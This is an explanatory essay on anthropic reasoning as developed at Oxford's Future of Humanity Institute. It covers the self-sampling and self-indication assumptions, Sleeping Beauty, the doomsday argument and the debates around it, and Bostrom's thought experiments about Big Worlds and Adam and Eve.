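# Anthropic reasoning and observation selection effects at the Future of Humanity Institute

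## What anthropic reasoning is and how it came to the institute

Anthropic reasoning is the study of what we can infer from evidence that we could observe only because we exist. Philosophers, cosmologists and researchers who study catastrophic risk use it to ask how common intelligent life is, how long humanity is likely to last, and whether the constants of physics need explaining. (The company Anthropic is unrelated.) Much of the work came from the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research group at Oxford University. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the institute in 2005, and it closed in 2024.

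### Nets and observers

The usual first illustration of an observation selection effect is a fishing net, an example that goes back to the astronomer Arthur Eddington in 1939. Bostrom begins with it in *A Primer on the Anthropic Principle*, the opening chapter of his book *Anthropic Bias* (2002). You pull a hundred fish out of a pond, and every one is longer than six inches. If the net takes fish at random, the catch is good evidence that the pond holds few or no fish much smaller than that. But if small fish slip through the mesh, the catch is no evidence about them, because you would have caught a hundred big fish whether or not the pond held any small ones.

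Bayes's rule puts numbers on the difference. A person's credence in a claim is the probability she gives it. The likelihood is how probable the evidence is if a given hypothesis is true. According to the rule, your credence in a hypothesis after seeing the evidence should equal your credence beforehand, times the likelihood, divided by the overall probability of the evidence. With H for the hypothesis and E for the evidence:

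P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

where P(E) = P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not-H) × P(not-H).

Suppose you give equal credence to "all the fish are big" and "half the fish are small", and you catch five fish, all big. With a random net and a well-stocked pond, the probability of that catch is 1 under the first hypothesis and (1/2)⁵ = 1/32 under the second, so your credence that all the fish are big rises from 1/2 to 32/33, about 97%. With the coarse net, which catches only big fish, the probability is 1 under both hypotheses, so your credence stays at 1/2 however many fish you catch.

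Statisticians often encounter this sort of bias. In 1936 the *Literary Digest*, an American magazine, wrongly forecast a large win for Alf Landon over Franklin Roosevelt. It had taken the addresses for its poll mainly from telephone books and car registries, but poor voters, who strongly favoured Roosevelt, often had neither a phone nor a car. During the Second World War the statistician Abraham Wald advised the military to armour its aircraft where the returning planes showed no damage, because planes hit in those places had not returned. Anders Sandberg retells Wald's case in *Observer selection effects*, notes he wrote at FHI.

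An observation selection effect arises because every observation needs an observer in a position to make it, so a better instrument cannot remove it the way a better mailing list would have fixed the *Digest*'s poll. For example, the fact that intelligent life evolved on Earth does not show that it evolves on most planets like Earth. Suppose it evolves on only one such planet in a billion. As long as the universe has enough planets for it to arise somewhere, anyone who wonders about the matter will still live on a planet where it did arise, or trace their ancestry to one. As with the coarse net, the likelihood is the same on both hypotheses, so credence should not change. More data of the same kind would not help. If we could question every alien civilisation by telepathy, all of them would report that life had evolved on their planet too, and we would learn nothing from this unless we knew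 how many had replied and how many planets there were. Our existence does count against a hypothesis that makes life so improbable that it would most likely have arisen nowhere.

The philosophers Ian Hacking, Phil Dowe and Roger White dispute this. They argue that we need to explain why life arose on *this* planet, and that a theory on which life arises easily does make that more probable. Bostrom rejects their reading. Both sides accept Bayes's rule but disagree about what the evidence is, and in particular about how to treat words such as "this", "here" and "I".

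Beliefs that need such words are called self-locating beliefs. They are about who, where or when one is, as opposed to what the world is like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) introduces them with a story by the philosopher John Perry, who once followed a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realised that he was that shopper. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, and he now came to believe "I am making a mess". The philosopher David Lewis imagined two gods who know every fact about their world, including that one god lives on the tallest mountain and the other on the coldest, but neither knows which of the two he is.

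Bayes's rule is ordinarily used to distribute credence over hypotheses about what the world is like. Anthropic problems require distributing credence jointly over these hypotheses and the observer's possible locations within each world, which becomes difficult when one possible world has more places where the observer could be than another.

### Sleeping Beauty and the incubator

Sleeping Beauty is the simplest problem of this kind. Robert Stalnaker named it after learning of such cases from Arnold Zuboff, and *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (Elga, 2000) made it widely known among philosophers. Researchers put Beauty to sleep for two days and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and after each waking they give her a drug that makes her forget it. She knows all this. The question is what her credence in heads should be when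 she first wakes.

One answer is that she should give heads a probability of 1/2, because the coin is fair, she knew that she would wake, and she has learnt nothing since. The other answer is 1/3, because if the researchers repeat the experiment many times, about a third of all wakings follow heads.

Elga argued for 1/3 without relying on repetitions of the experiment. On waking, Beauty is in one of three predicaments: heads and Monday, tails and Monday, or tails and Tuesday. If someone told her that the coin had landed tails, she would have no reason to favour Monday over Tuesday, so the two tails predicaments deserve equal credence. Suppose instead that someone tells her it is Monday. The researchers wake her on Monday however the coin lands, so they could toss it after that waking. Her credence in heads should then be 1/2, because the coin is fair and has not yet been tossed. So heads-and-Monday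 deserves the same credence as tails-and-Monday, which makes all three predicaments equal and gives each a credence of 1/3.

Lewis defended 1/2. Both answers have awkward consequences. Someone who answers 1/2 and accepts the first half of Elga's argument has credences of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 in the three predicaments. On learning that it is Monday, she must raise her credence in heads to (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3, even though the coin may not have been tossed yet. Someone who answers 1/3 knows in advance that her credence will drop from 1/2 to 1/3 on Monday, although she will learn no new fact about the world and suffer no lapse of memory before then. This violates Bas van Fraassen's Reflection principle, under which a rational person who foresees such a credence should adopt it now. Elga accepted this consequence. In his view, Beauty's credence may change because, once awake, she treats what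 day it is as relevant to the coin's outcome, which she did not do before. In *Sleeping Beauty and Self-Location* (2007), Bostrom judged that neither side had yet gained a decisive advantage and proposed a hybrid of the two.

The incubator is a variant with two people in place of two wakings. Bostrom sets it out in *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption*, a later chapter of the 2002 book. In an otherwise empty world a machine tosses a fair coin. On heads it makes one room with a black-bearded man inside. On tails it makes two rooms, one with a black-bearded man and one with a white-bearded man. The rooms are dark, every occupant knows the set-up, and you are an occupant. (Bostrom's chapter has the coin the other way round, with tails for the single man. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Conservation of expected evidence and random sampling*, has heads for one person, which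 lines the case up with Sleeping Beauty.)

The self-sampling assumption (SSA) and the self-indication assumption (SIA) give different answers. Under SSA, you reason as if you were picked at random from all the observers who actually exist in your reference class, the set of observers you count yourself among. Under SIA, you reason as if you were picked at random from all *possible* observers, which favours hypotheses on which more observers exist. Bostrom uses the name SIA only for this favouring of hypotheses with more observers, and adds it to SSA. The calculations below use the combined rule.

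SSA leaves the probabilities of heads and tails at 1/2 each, then divides each probability equally among the people that outcome creates. The one man on heads gets 1/2, and the two men on tails get 1/4 each. SIA first multiplies the probability of each outcome by the number of people it creates, which gives 1/2 × 1 = 1/2 for heads and 1/2 × 2 = 1 for tails. Dividing by the total of 3/2 turns these into 1/3 and 2/3, so the two men on tails get 1/3 each.

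| Case | SSA | SIA |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, you have the black beard | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Tails, you have the black beard | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Tails, you have the white beard | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| **Credence in heads, in the dark** | **1/2** | **1/3** |
| Credence in heads after seeing a black beard | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Credence in heads after seeing a white beard | 0 | 0 |

The lower rows show the credences after the lights go on, calculated with Bayes's rule. A black beard has probability 1 on heads and 1/2 on tails. The credence in heads therefore becomes (1 × 1/2) / (1 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 2/3 under SSA and (1 × 1/3) / (1 × 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3) = 1/2 under SIA.

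Bostrom shows that, even though the coin is fair, you can't coherently answer 1/2 both before and after the lights go on, though you can give that answer at either time alone. Seeing a white beard in the mirror would prove tails. Because that sight would raise your credence in tails, seeing a black beard must lower it and so raise your credence in heads.

Repeating the experiment does not settle whether SSA or SIA is right. In a thousand runs, the machine makes about 500 men on heads and 1,000 on tails. Half the runs are heads runs, which matches SSA's answer, and a third of the men live in one, which matches SIA's. The dispute is over which proportion a man in the dark should use as his probability of heads. The LessWrong post argues against SIA that nobody drew you at random from a stock of souls waiting for a body, so you were not twice as likely to exist on tails, and finding that you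 exist is not evidence for tails. A supporter of SIA need not believe in waiting souls, but does need some other explanation of why one's own existence should count as evidence.

Sandberg applies the two answers to Sleeping Beauty, with 1/2 for SSA and 1/3 for SIA. The parallel with the incubator is a little loose. He gives SSA the answer 1/2 because there is one sleeper however the coin falls, but SIA gives 1/3 only if one counts stretches of experience instead of people, whereas in the incubator counting people is enough.

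This reasoning matters outside philosophy because the same calculation can be applied to human extinction. If we replace heads and tails with a short and a long human future, and the black beard with an early place in the order of births, we get the doomsday argument that early extinction is more probable than we would otherwise think.

### From Carter to Oxford

Scientists used observation selection effects before anyone had named them. In 1961 the physicist Robert Dicke used one to explain away some rough numerical matches between physical constants and features of the cosmos. Those matches had led Eddington and Paul Dirac to look for new physics. The cosmologist Brandon Carter coined the term "anthropic principle" in 1974 as a counterpart to the Copernican principle, which says we should not expect to occupy a privileged central place in the universe. Carter's weak principle is that our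 location must be privileged to the extent that observers can exist there. His strong principle is that the universe as a whole must allow observers to exist at some stage.

Carter later regretted the word "anthropic", because the reasoning concerns observers in general, not just humans. The confusion grew in 1986, when John Barrow and Frank Tipler brought the subject to a wider public in *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle* and added several principles of their own, including the claim that intelligent information processing must arise and will then never die out. Bostrom eventually counted more than thirty anthropic principles, some with hardly any bearing on selection effects, which gave physicists some reason to avoid the subject.

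The philosopher John Leslie did much to clear this up. He was also the first to discuss in print the doomsday argument, which Carter had devised but not published. Leslie argued from thought experiments in which people bet on which group they belong to, but he never stated a general rule of sampling. The astrophysicist Richard Gott, who had independently devised a version of the doomsday argument, stated one in 1993: your place among intelligent observers is a random pick from all of them, past, present and future. Sandberg notes that this can be read as another wording of SSA. In his doctoral thesis, *Observational selection effects and probability*, Bostrom (2000) developed a full theory built on such a rule. He found the existing anthropic principles inadequate and proposed SSA to replace them, with applications from cosmology and evolutionary biology to traffic planning.

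Bostrom's *Anthropic Bias* (2002) and his paper on whether we live in a computer simulation (2003) both predate FHI. Sandberg (2024), in the insider's history *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, says that Bostrom was working on selection effects before FHI existed, but his footnote dates *Anthropic Bias* to 2013, the year of a reprint. FHI's closing page lists the simulation paper among the institute's key papers and labels it "pre-FHI".

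FHI opened in 2005 for an initial term of three years, with money from James Martin, who also funded the Oxford school that first housed it. In its early years it had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and at its peak, shortly before the pandemic, it had around 40 staff. They worked on human enhancement, existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential) and, later, artificial intelligence. Anthropics was always a secondary subject, part of the institute's work on how to reason about things as uncertain as the far future. Researchers used it mostly to estimate the probability of a catastrophe or the rarity of life.

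Few people worked on it. Bostrom wrote with the physicist Max Tegmark in 2005 on how to bound the risk of a catastrophe that would leave no observers, and with Sandberg and Milan Ćirković in 2010 on past disasters that no observers could find in their own history. Ćirković had worked with Bostrom before the institute existed. *Papers by Nick Bostrom*, a dated list, includes joint papers by the two on cosmology in 2000 and against SIA in 2003. Stuart Armstrong, whom FHI hired as a technical researcher on AI safety, studied choices rather than probabilities. In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (2011), he pointed out that a follower of SSA and a follower of SIA can disagree about every probability and still always act alike. In 2019, Toby Ord and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, with the biologist Michael Bonsall, estimated an upper limit on the natural rate of human extinction. Snyder-Beattie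 led a paper in 2021 on what the timing of evolution on Earth implies about life elsewhere.

By then the institute was shrinking. Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze FHI's hiring and fundraising from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. FHI closed on 16 April 2024. Sandberg blames a gradual suffocation by faculty bureaucracy, but warns that his history is not unbiased. The university called the closure a difficult decision and acknowledged the institute's contribution to its field, in a statement reproduced in the LessWrong thread *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*.

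## The doomsday argument, 1983 to 2001

The doomsday argument concerns how many people will ever live. Its defenders treat our place in the order of human births, which each of us knows roughly, as evidence that the final total will be small. They argue that this evidence should raise whatever probability we previously gave to early extinction, possibly by a great deal, though they do not claim to know that extinction is near.

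In *Doomsday Revisited*, Carter (2022) recalls presenting the argument at a meeting in Cambridge about forty years earlier. His 1983 paper, *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution*, applies the same Bayesian method to the evolution of life. Leslie, who had heard rumours of the argument from Tipler, published it in 1989, and it is now often named after both Carter and Leslie.

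### From urns to birth ranks

Two urns stand in front of you, one with ten balls and the other with a million. The balls in each urn are numbered from 1 up. You do not know which urn is which. You draw a ball at random from the left urn, and it is number 7. The chance of drawing that ball is 1/10 if the urn holds ten and 1/1,000,000 if it holds a million. If you initially thought both possibilities equally likely, Bayes's rule now gives you a credence of 99.999% that the left urn holds ten balls.

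Bostrom (1996), in *Investigations into the Doomsday Argument*, answers the objection that drawing a particular number proves nothing because any number is an improbable draw from a large urn. He replies that only the difference between the probabilities of drawing that number from each urn matters. A number above ten would have ruled out the small urn, so drawing a number no higher than ten must count in its favour.

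Now put people in place of balls and birth ranks in place of numbers. Bostrom, in *The Doomsday Argument*, a chapter of his 2002 book, works through a case with only two possible totals:

- H1: 200 billion humans will ever live. Prior credence 5%.
- H2: 200 trillion humans will ever live. Prior credence 95%.

These priors come from ordinary evidence about war, disease, asteroids and so on. About 60 billion people had lived by the start of this century, so that is roughly your birth rank, R. If you may treat yourself as a random pick from all the humans who will ever live, which is what SSA allows when the reference class is the human species, the chance of having exactly that rank is one in 200 billion on H1 and one in 200 trillion on H2. Then:

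P(H1 | R) = (0.05 × 1/200 billion) / (0.05 × 1/200 billion + 0.95 × 1/200 trillion) ≈ 0.98

Your initial odds for the smaller total were 1 to 19. Your rank is a thousand times as probable under the smaller total as under the larger one, so the odds become 1,000 to 19 in favour of the smaller. Any rank below 200 billion, such as 5 billion or 150 billion, would have given the same result.

The conclusion depends heavily on the prior. Someone who started with a credence of one in 100,000 in the smaller total would end at about 1%. Leslie, who surveyed the dangers at length, put the prior chance of extinction within two centuries at around 5%. Although he firmly believed in the argument, he gave humanity a 70% chance of colonising the galaxy. He thought the argument loses much of its force if the world is indeterministic.

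Even a small total number of human lives would not determine when humanity will end. At the Cambridge meeting, Carter assumed that the human population had always doubled at a steady rate, which would make the number of past lives about equal to the number of people now alive. On that model, growth would have to stop drastically within a few generations. He then looked at the United Nations' population estimates and found that the doubling time had been shrinking. He now puts past lives at about ten times the present population, and expects roughly the same number of future lives, about 100 billion. A large population could reach that number in a few generations, but a much smaller one could take a very long time.

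### Whether a rank you always knew can be evidence

An obvious reason to doubt the urn analogy is that nobody drew you the way you drew the ball, and you have always known which century you live in.

Leslie's answer, which Bostrom adopted in 1996, is the amnesia chamber thought experiment. Suppose you have forgotten when you live, and you give equal credence to FEW (few people will ever exist) and MANY (many will). If you then learned that your birth rank was higher than the total number of people under FEW, you would be certain of MANY. So learning that your rank is low enough to fit both must raise your credence in FEW, just as seeing a black beard in the incubator raises your credence that the machine made only one man. In real life you have had this information all along, but if you never noticed that it bears on extinction, you have not taken it into account and should now.

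Robin Hanson (1998), in *Critiquing the Doomsday Argument*, asks why priors should be defined in the amnesia case. The case assumes that you would have existed at some point in human history whatever happened, which leaves out the possibility that you never existed. It is also unclear how much you are supposed to have forgotten. Someone who knows that she lives in a city on Earth has different possibilities to consider from someone who cannot rule out being a hunter-gatherer, or a computer mind in space. This complaint seems fair, because the amnesia chamber shows that a shift must follow from certain starting credences but gives no reason to adopt them.

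### How SIA restores the 5%

SIA changes the starting credences by weighting each hypothesis by the number of observers it implies, before you consider your rank. In the worked case, this multiplies the 5% credence in the smaller total by 200 billion and the 95% credence in the larger by 200 trillion, which turns odds of 1 to 19 into odds of 1 to 19,000. Updating on your rank then multiplies the odds of the smaller total by a thousand, as before, which returns them to 1 to 19.

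| Stage | 200 billion | 200 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary evidence only | 5% | 95% |
| Birth rank added, without SIA | 98% | 2% |
| SIA weighting, rank not yet considered | 0.005% | 99.995% |
| SIA weighting, then birth rank | 5% | 95% |

SIA multiplies the probability of a hypothesis with N observers by N, and learning one's birth rank multiplies it by 1/N, so the two factors cancel for any N. One way to picture SIA's answer is to imagine many human histories, of which 5% end at 200 billion people and the rest at 200 trillion. Each history contains exactly one sixty-billionth person, so only 5% of those people live in a short history.

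The Dutch philosopher Dennis Dieks had the idea in 1992, and the physicists Tomáš Kopf, Pavel Krtouš and Don Page showed in 1994 that the two steps cancel exactly. Bostrom named the assumption in 1996, at first calling it the "Self-Indication Axiom". He warned that one should apply both steps or neither, since someone who adopts SIA but leaves out their birth rank becomes absurdly confident of a long future. He rejected SIA, and whether it is acceptable on its own is a separate dispute.

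A similar cancelling can happen under SSA if there are other people. In a simple case from Bostrom's 1996 paper, a thousand people exist, and then a coin toss adds either one more or ten more. You learn that you are one of the people added. They make up about 0.1% of everyone if the coin added one and about 1% if it added ten, so you should now think it about ten times as likely that the coin added ten. This doesn't require weighting by possible observers, because all the people you compare yourself with exist.

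Bostrom, in *The Doomsday Argument is Alive and Kicking* (1999), applied this to aliens. Suppose we knew that the universe holds a million civilisations that each reach 200 billion people and a million that each reach 200 trillion. Nearly everyone lives in a large civilisation, so the fact that you are human, and not a member of some other species, multiplies the odds that humanity is one of the large ones by a thousand. Your early rank divides those odds by a thousand, which leaves you with the 5% you started from. Bostrom concluded that the doomsday argument works as intended only where there are no outsiders, people who belong in the reference class but whom the calculation ignores. Leslie did not accept this requirement. In Bostrom's view, merely suspecting that aliens exist is not enough to escape the argument. If we do not know what share of civilisations die young, our early rank is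 evidence that the share is larger than we thought.

### Gott's argument from elapsed time

In *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993), a paper in *Nature*, Richard Gott made a bolder kind of prediction. He reasoned, as Gott puts it there, that few of the places where an observer could be are special and many are not, so you are probably in one that is not. He applied this to time. If the present moment is equally likely to fall anywhere in the life of some thing, there is a 95% chance that it falls in the middle 95% of that life. At the start of that stretch 2.5% of the life has passed, and 39 times as much is still to come. At the end of it, 1/39 as much is still to come. So with 95% confidence:

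(time elapsed) / 39 < time remaining < 39 × (time elapsed)

Gott first saw the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. His formula gives a wall of that age a remaining lifetime of between about eleven weeks and 312 years. The wall fell twenty years later. For a species 200,000 years old, the formula gives between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years.

Bostrom thinks one should count births instead of years because the population has grown so much. From 60 billion past births, the estimate is between 1.5 billion and 2.3 trillion future births. If the population levelled off at 12 billion and people lived about 80 years, there would be a 75% chance of humanity ending within 1,200 years. Gott put the chance that we will colonise the galaxy at about one in a billion.

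Leslie's version doesn't use Gott's formula. He starts with a prior over the possible total number of humans and uses birth rank to update it. Gott has no prior, so he has to assume that nothing else we know bears on how long a thing will last. Bostrom's counterexample is a gang member on the way to blow up Stonehenge tonight with a truckload of explosives. That person should not use the monument's age to predict how long it will last. We also know a good deal about threats to humanity, so if Gott restricts his formula to cases where we know nothing relevant, he can't apply it to our species.

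Gott also needs a premise about how the moment of observation is chosen. Bostrom's 1996 paper has an example that illustrates this, though he uses it for a different purpose. A new washing machine may stop at any time within an hour, with every moment equally likely. You look in after 15 minutes and it is still running. The chance that it will still be running half an hour later is one third, because it would have to stop in the last 15 of the remaining 45 minutes. But suppose that a computer programmed with the stopping time had picked the moment of your visit at random from the machine's running time. Then an early visit is evidence of a short run, and by Bayes's rule the chance falls to about 21%. Gott has to assume that all his observations are of this second kind. He admits some exceptions, such as a guest at a wedding, who is there because the marriage is beginning, but he gives no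 general test for them. In *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000), the physicist Carlton Caves finds a little truth in Gott's proposal but rejects the universal predictive power that Gott attributes to it.

Gott tested the formula on the 313 world leaders who were in power on the day his paper appeared. *Space Longevity* reports that the 95% prediction had come true for 94.55% of them, with one case still open. This is a good result for an average over hundreds of leaders about whom Gott used no other information, but it gives much less support to a forecast for one species about which we know a lot.

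### The exchange with Korb and Oliver

Bostrom had a particular reason to care whether the argument worked. In a mailing-list post titled *The Doomsday argument*, Bostrom (1997) called it a potential refutation of the core of transhumanism, which looks forward to people using technology to outgrow their biological limits. He eventually learned of more than a hundred objections to the argument, many of them inconsistent with one another. The best known are those of Kevin Korb and Jonathan Oliver, who published *A Refutation of the Doomsday Argument* in *Mind* in 1998. Bostrom replied in the same journal the next year.

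Korb and Oliver held that a sample of one is "catastrophically" small, so the prior will always dominate. Bostrom countered with the urn example, in which drawing a single ball raises the credence in one hypothesis from 50% to 99.999%. Korb and Oliver accepted that figure but thought it arose because the example has only two hypotheses. They argued that with more hypotheses, one can make the expected population as large as one likes.

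Their own example had 2,048 equally probable totals, from one billion people up to 2,048 billion, and a reader who is the sixty-billionth person. Bostrom noted that even here the argument cuts the expected population by 43%, from 994 billion to 562 billion. (The 994 billion seems to be a slip, because it is half the gap between 60 and 2,048 and so leaves out the 60 billion people who have already lived. Including them makes the starting figure 1,054 billion and the cut 47%, which helps his case.) He also denied that anyone may choose the hypotheses to suit the answer. Otherwise, a person frightened by the Cuban missile crisis could have calmed down by considering larger populations. The right prior is the one that ordinary evidence supports, whether or not one accepts the doomsday argument.

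Korb and Oliver also objected to the argument's track record. If each member of a population that dies out after 1,000 people guesses that the total will be at most twice his or her own rank, 501 are right and 499 are wrong, hardly better than tossing a coin. Bostrom replied that Korb and Oliver had picked the guess on which a believer would accept even odds, so believers should barely gain. Had they guessed "at most three times my rank", 667 would have been right, and with thirty times, 967. Korb and Oliver (1999), in *Comment on Nick Bostrom's 'the doomsday argument is alive and kicking'*, answered that the advantage from the even-odds guess shrinks towards zero in larger populations, and that a principle that recommends such bets is a bad guide even if believers decline them. Bostrom was unconvinced, since the people who take the bets still come out slightly ahead.

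He seems to have the stronger case on the numbers. But the tally counts people within a single history, and a supporter of SIA would say to count across many possible histories, where the advantage disappears. Neither side raised that point in this part of the exchange.

Another of their objections applies the argument to the reader's own life. If you number the minutes since you first learned that the argument might apply to you, you are in the first few, so by the same reasoning you should expect to die before you finish the article. Bostrom answers first that your prior probability of dying in the next half-hour is tiny and will still be tiny after a considerable shift. He also answers that other people's lives count as outsiders. You know roughly how long people live, so the calculation for the aliens applies and the shift cancels.

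Korb and Oliver also found it far-fetched that anyone is a random pick from the species, because our genes could not have appeared before those of our ancestors. Bostrom answered with a thought experiment of Leslie's. An experimenter rears three people of one sex in one century and 5,000 of the other sex in another. You are one of them, and you know only that you are female. If everyone bets that the larger batch shares his or her sex, 5,000 win and three lose. The bet is sensible even though your genes made you female whichever batch was larger.

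### Living early, and the choice of reference class

Other critics say that we know too much about ourselves, including that we live early, to count as a random sample, and that a Cro-Magnon who used the argument would have been badly wrong. Bostrom replies in *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*, the next chapter of the 2002 book, that a ball drawn at random is still a random draw after you have read its number and examined it under a microscope. A sound method can also mislead a few unlucky people, such as the Cro-Magnon. If everyone who ever lives guesses that they are not in the first tenth of all humans, 90% of them will be right.

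Bostrom had no such answer to the objection that the reference class is arbitrary, but in 1996 he could set some limits on it. The class cannot include oak trees, since you could not have been an oak. It also cannot consist of everyone born on your birthday or later, because you would then be early in the class regardless of how long humanity will last. Leslie and Carter were willing to allow this last class because the prior chance of humanity ending in the very week of your birth is so small that no absurd conclusion follows. Bostrom disagreed because the prior stays the same whichever class you pick, while the size of the probability shift changes, so the prior can offset the shift for at most one class.

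That still leaves many candidates, including all conscious beings, everyone who could understand the doomsday argument, and everyone who actually thinks about it. The choice can change the conclusion altogether. If only people who think about the argument count, our early place among them might mean only that people will soon lose interest in it. In 1999 Bostrom still called the problem unsolved, and serious for anyone who believes the argument.

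By then Bostrom saw more clearly than Leslie or Gott where the argument could fail. The argument starts from whatever prior a person already holds, and Bayes's rule is not in dispute. It could fail at the assumption that, if N people will ever live, you have a 1/N chance of having your birth rank. Leslie had justified this assumption by saying that, lacking evidence to the contrary, one should think of one's position as fairly typical. Bostrom replaced this loose advice with SSA, and so separated the premise from the thought experiments used to present it. Sober (2003), in *An empirical critique of two versions of the doomsday argument*, also argues that Gott's and Leslie's arguments depend mainly on assumptions about sampling, but he holds that those assumptions have testable consequences.

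In his 2001 *Synthese* paper, *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe*, Bostrom finds the doomsday argument's premise, the self-sampling assumption (SSA), in the methods of cosmology and in problems about games whose players forget their earlier moves. According to the abstract in his *Preprint archive*, the paper gives two lines of argument for SSA and then a series of thought experiments in which SSA appears to imply backward causation and psychic powers. He thought cosmologists could not simply drop SSA, because if the universe is so large that someone somewhere makes every possible observation, they need something like it to test any theory against what we see. By 2002 he had concluded that the doomsday argument fails because of its choice of reference class.

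## Bostrom's theory of 2002: sampling, observer-moments and the reference class

Bostrom thought that science could not do without SSA, even though dropping it would be the quickest way to escape the doomsday argument. In *Anthropic Bias* (2002) he tries to keep the rule where cosmologists need it and avoid its stranger results. His solution depends almost entirely on who belongs in the reference class.

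### Why cosmologists need the rule

According to the theories cosmologists favoured when Bostrom was writing, space is infinite and contains infinitely many black holes. Black holes emit radiation at random, so any physical object has a tiny chance of coming out of one, including a human brain in any state. With infinitely many black holes, every possible human experience, such as seeming to read a thermometer that does not exist, is certain to occur in some brain somewhere. Bostrom calls a universe large and random enough for this a "Big World", and he calls the stray brains "freak observers".

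Bostrom (2002), in *Self-Locating Belief in Big Worlds*, argues that this seems to make observation useless. Let T1 be the theory that the cosmic background radiation, the faint glow left over from the Big Bang, has a temperature of about 2.7 kelvin, which is what astronomers measure. Let T2 be a rival theory that puts it at 3.1 kelvin. Write B for the claim that we live in a Big World and E for the evidence that someone observes 2.7 kelvin. By Bayes's rule:

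P(T1 | E and B) = P(E | T1 and B) × P(T1 | B) / P(E | B)

In a Big World, someone observes 2.7 kelvin whichever theory is true. P(E | T1 and B) and P(E | B) are therefore both 1, and E does not change the credence in T1. The same goes for T2, and for theories in every other science. If this were right, astronomers would have no reason to keep making observations once they had established that the universe is infinite.

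Assuming that our observations are mostly accurate does not help, because random processes can also produce a working instrument along with the brain that reads it, or a small patch of space that really is at an unusual temperature. Somebody would therefore accurately observe 2.7 kelvin even if T2 were true.

Bostrom responds by stating the evidence more fully, as the fact that *we* observe 2.7 kelvin. If T1 is true, almost everyone who measures the radiation competently gets that value, while if T2 is true, only freak observers and people in freak surroundings do. SSA lets us treat these fractions of observers as probabilities, so the measurement strongly supports T1 after all.

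Bostrom gives a small example of the same inference, called Blackbeards and Whitebeards. God tosses a fair coin and makes three people in three rooms. On heads, two have black beards and one has a white beard. On tails, one has a black beard and two have white beards. You look in the mirror and see a black beard. Someone sees a black beard on either outcome, but two thirds of the people do on heads and only one third on tails, so your credence in heads should rise from 1/2 to 2/3.

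Carter's anthropic principles are too weak for this purpose because they only rule out places with no observers. Bostrom (2005) imagines a theory with 100 universes, of which 90 are lifeless, nine hold a million observers each, and one holds a billion. Carter's principles imply that we are not in one of the lifeless 90, but not that we should expect to be in the most populous universe, where more than 99% of all observers live.

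This case for SSA has two gaps. First, in an infinite universe, infinitely many observers see 2.7 kelvin and infinitely many see something else, so the fraction who see 2.7 kelvin has no definite value. Bostrom sets this aside by assuming a finite but enormous universe, and suggests that a full theory would compare densities of observers in space. As he states it, SSA does not cover the infinite universes that raised the problem. Second, the argument shows only that cosmologists need some rule for evidence about what "we" observe, and Bostrom calls only for "SSA, or something like it".

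### Eve, the deer, the gamma-ray bursts and Joe

*The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe* (Bostrom 2001) examines cases where SSA goes wrong, or seems to. All of them use the widest possible reference class, everyone who will ever live.

Adam and Eve are the first two humans. They know that if Eve has a child, God will expel them from Eden and they will have billions of descendants. If she doesn't, they will be the only people ever. On ordinary medical grounds, the chance that sex will lead to pregnancy is, say, one half. A serpent tells them not to worry. If there are going to be more than two billion people, the chance of being one of the first two is less than one in a billion, whereas if there are only ever two, it is 1. By Bayes's rule, Eve's risk of pregnancy is therefore below one in a billion. The serpent's arithmetic is correct under SSA however much Eve knows about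 human reproduction, so she seems able to foresee the outcome of a chance event merely from her place in history.

In a second story, Lazy Adam, the couple have a method of conceiving that never fails. Adam is tired of hunting, so they firmly resolve to have a child unless a wounded deer limps past their cave that morning. The ordinary chance of such a deer is one in ten thousand. But if no deer comes, they will have billions of descendants, and it would be extraordinary for them to be the first two people. If the total would be two billion, Adam should be about 99.999% confident that a deer will come. He seems able to summon deer by an act of will. In a variant, Adam shuffles a pack of cards and Eve decides afterwards that the top card shall have been the queen of spades. They resolve to have a child unless it is, and their resolution seems to affect the earlier shuffle.

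Bostrom's next case, unlike the one about Adam, is one that people might conceivably carry out. In the year 2100 an all-powerful and permanent world government, UN++, learns that a series of gamma-ray bursts threatens human settlements. Astronomers give each burst a 90% chance. The government resolves that for every burst that happens, it will build enough space colonies to multiply the total number of humans who will ever live by some large factor. For a single burst and a factor of a thousand, the odds on the burst start at 9 to 1. Our early birth rank is a thousand times less probable if the burst happens, so the odds fall to 9 to 1,000. The burst's probability drops from 90% to under 1%, as though the government's policy could prevent it.

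In the Quantum Joe thought experiment, Joe is alone in the cosmos. He builds a device that outputs a digit from 0 to 9, each with an objective chance of one in ten, and connects it to a machine that will make ten thousand clones of him unless the digit is 0. If it is 0, no one else will ever exist. Under SSA, Joe should be about 99.9% confident that the digit will be 0, even though he knows the physics perfectly. This appears to violate David Lewis's Principal Principle, which says that if you know an event's objective chance, your credence in the event should match it.

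Bostrom doesn't think these cases show that SSA commits anyone to magic. In *Paradoxes of the Self-Sampling Assumption*, the book's ninth chapter, he distinguishes what Adam should expect from what would happen. An onlooker who knew the same facts about the world but was not in Adam's reference class would put the chance of a deer at one in ten thousand. To work out what would have happened had Adam tried his scheme, Bostrom follows Lewis and considers the possible world most like ours, with the same laws and the same history up to that morning. We can be sure that no deer comes in that world because we know that many people were born after Adam. Adam can't reason this way because he doesn't know that we will exist, so he would be rational to expect a deer, even though he would be wrong.

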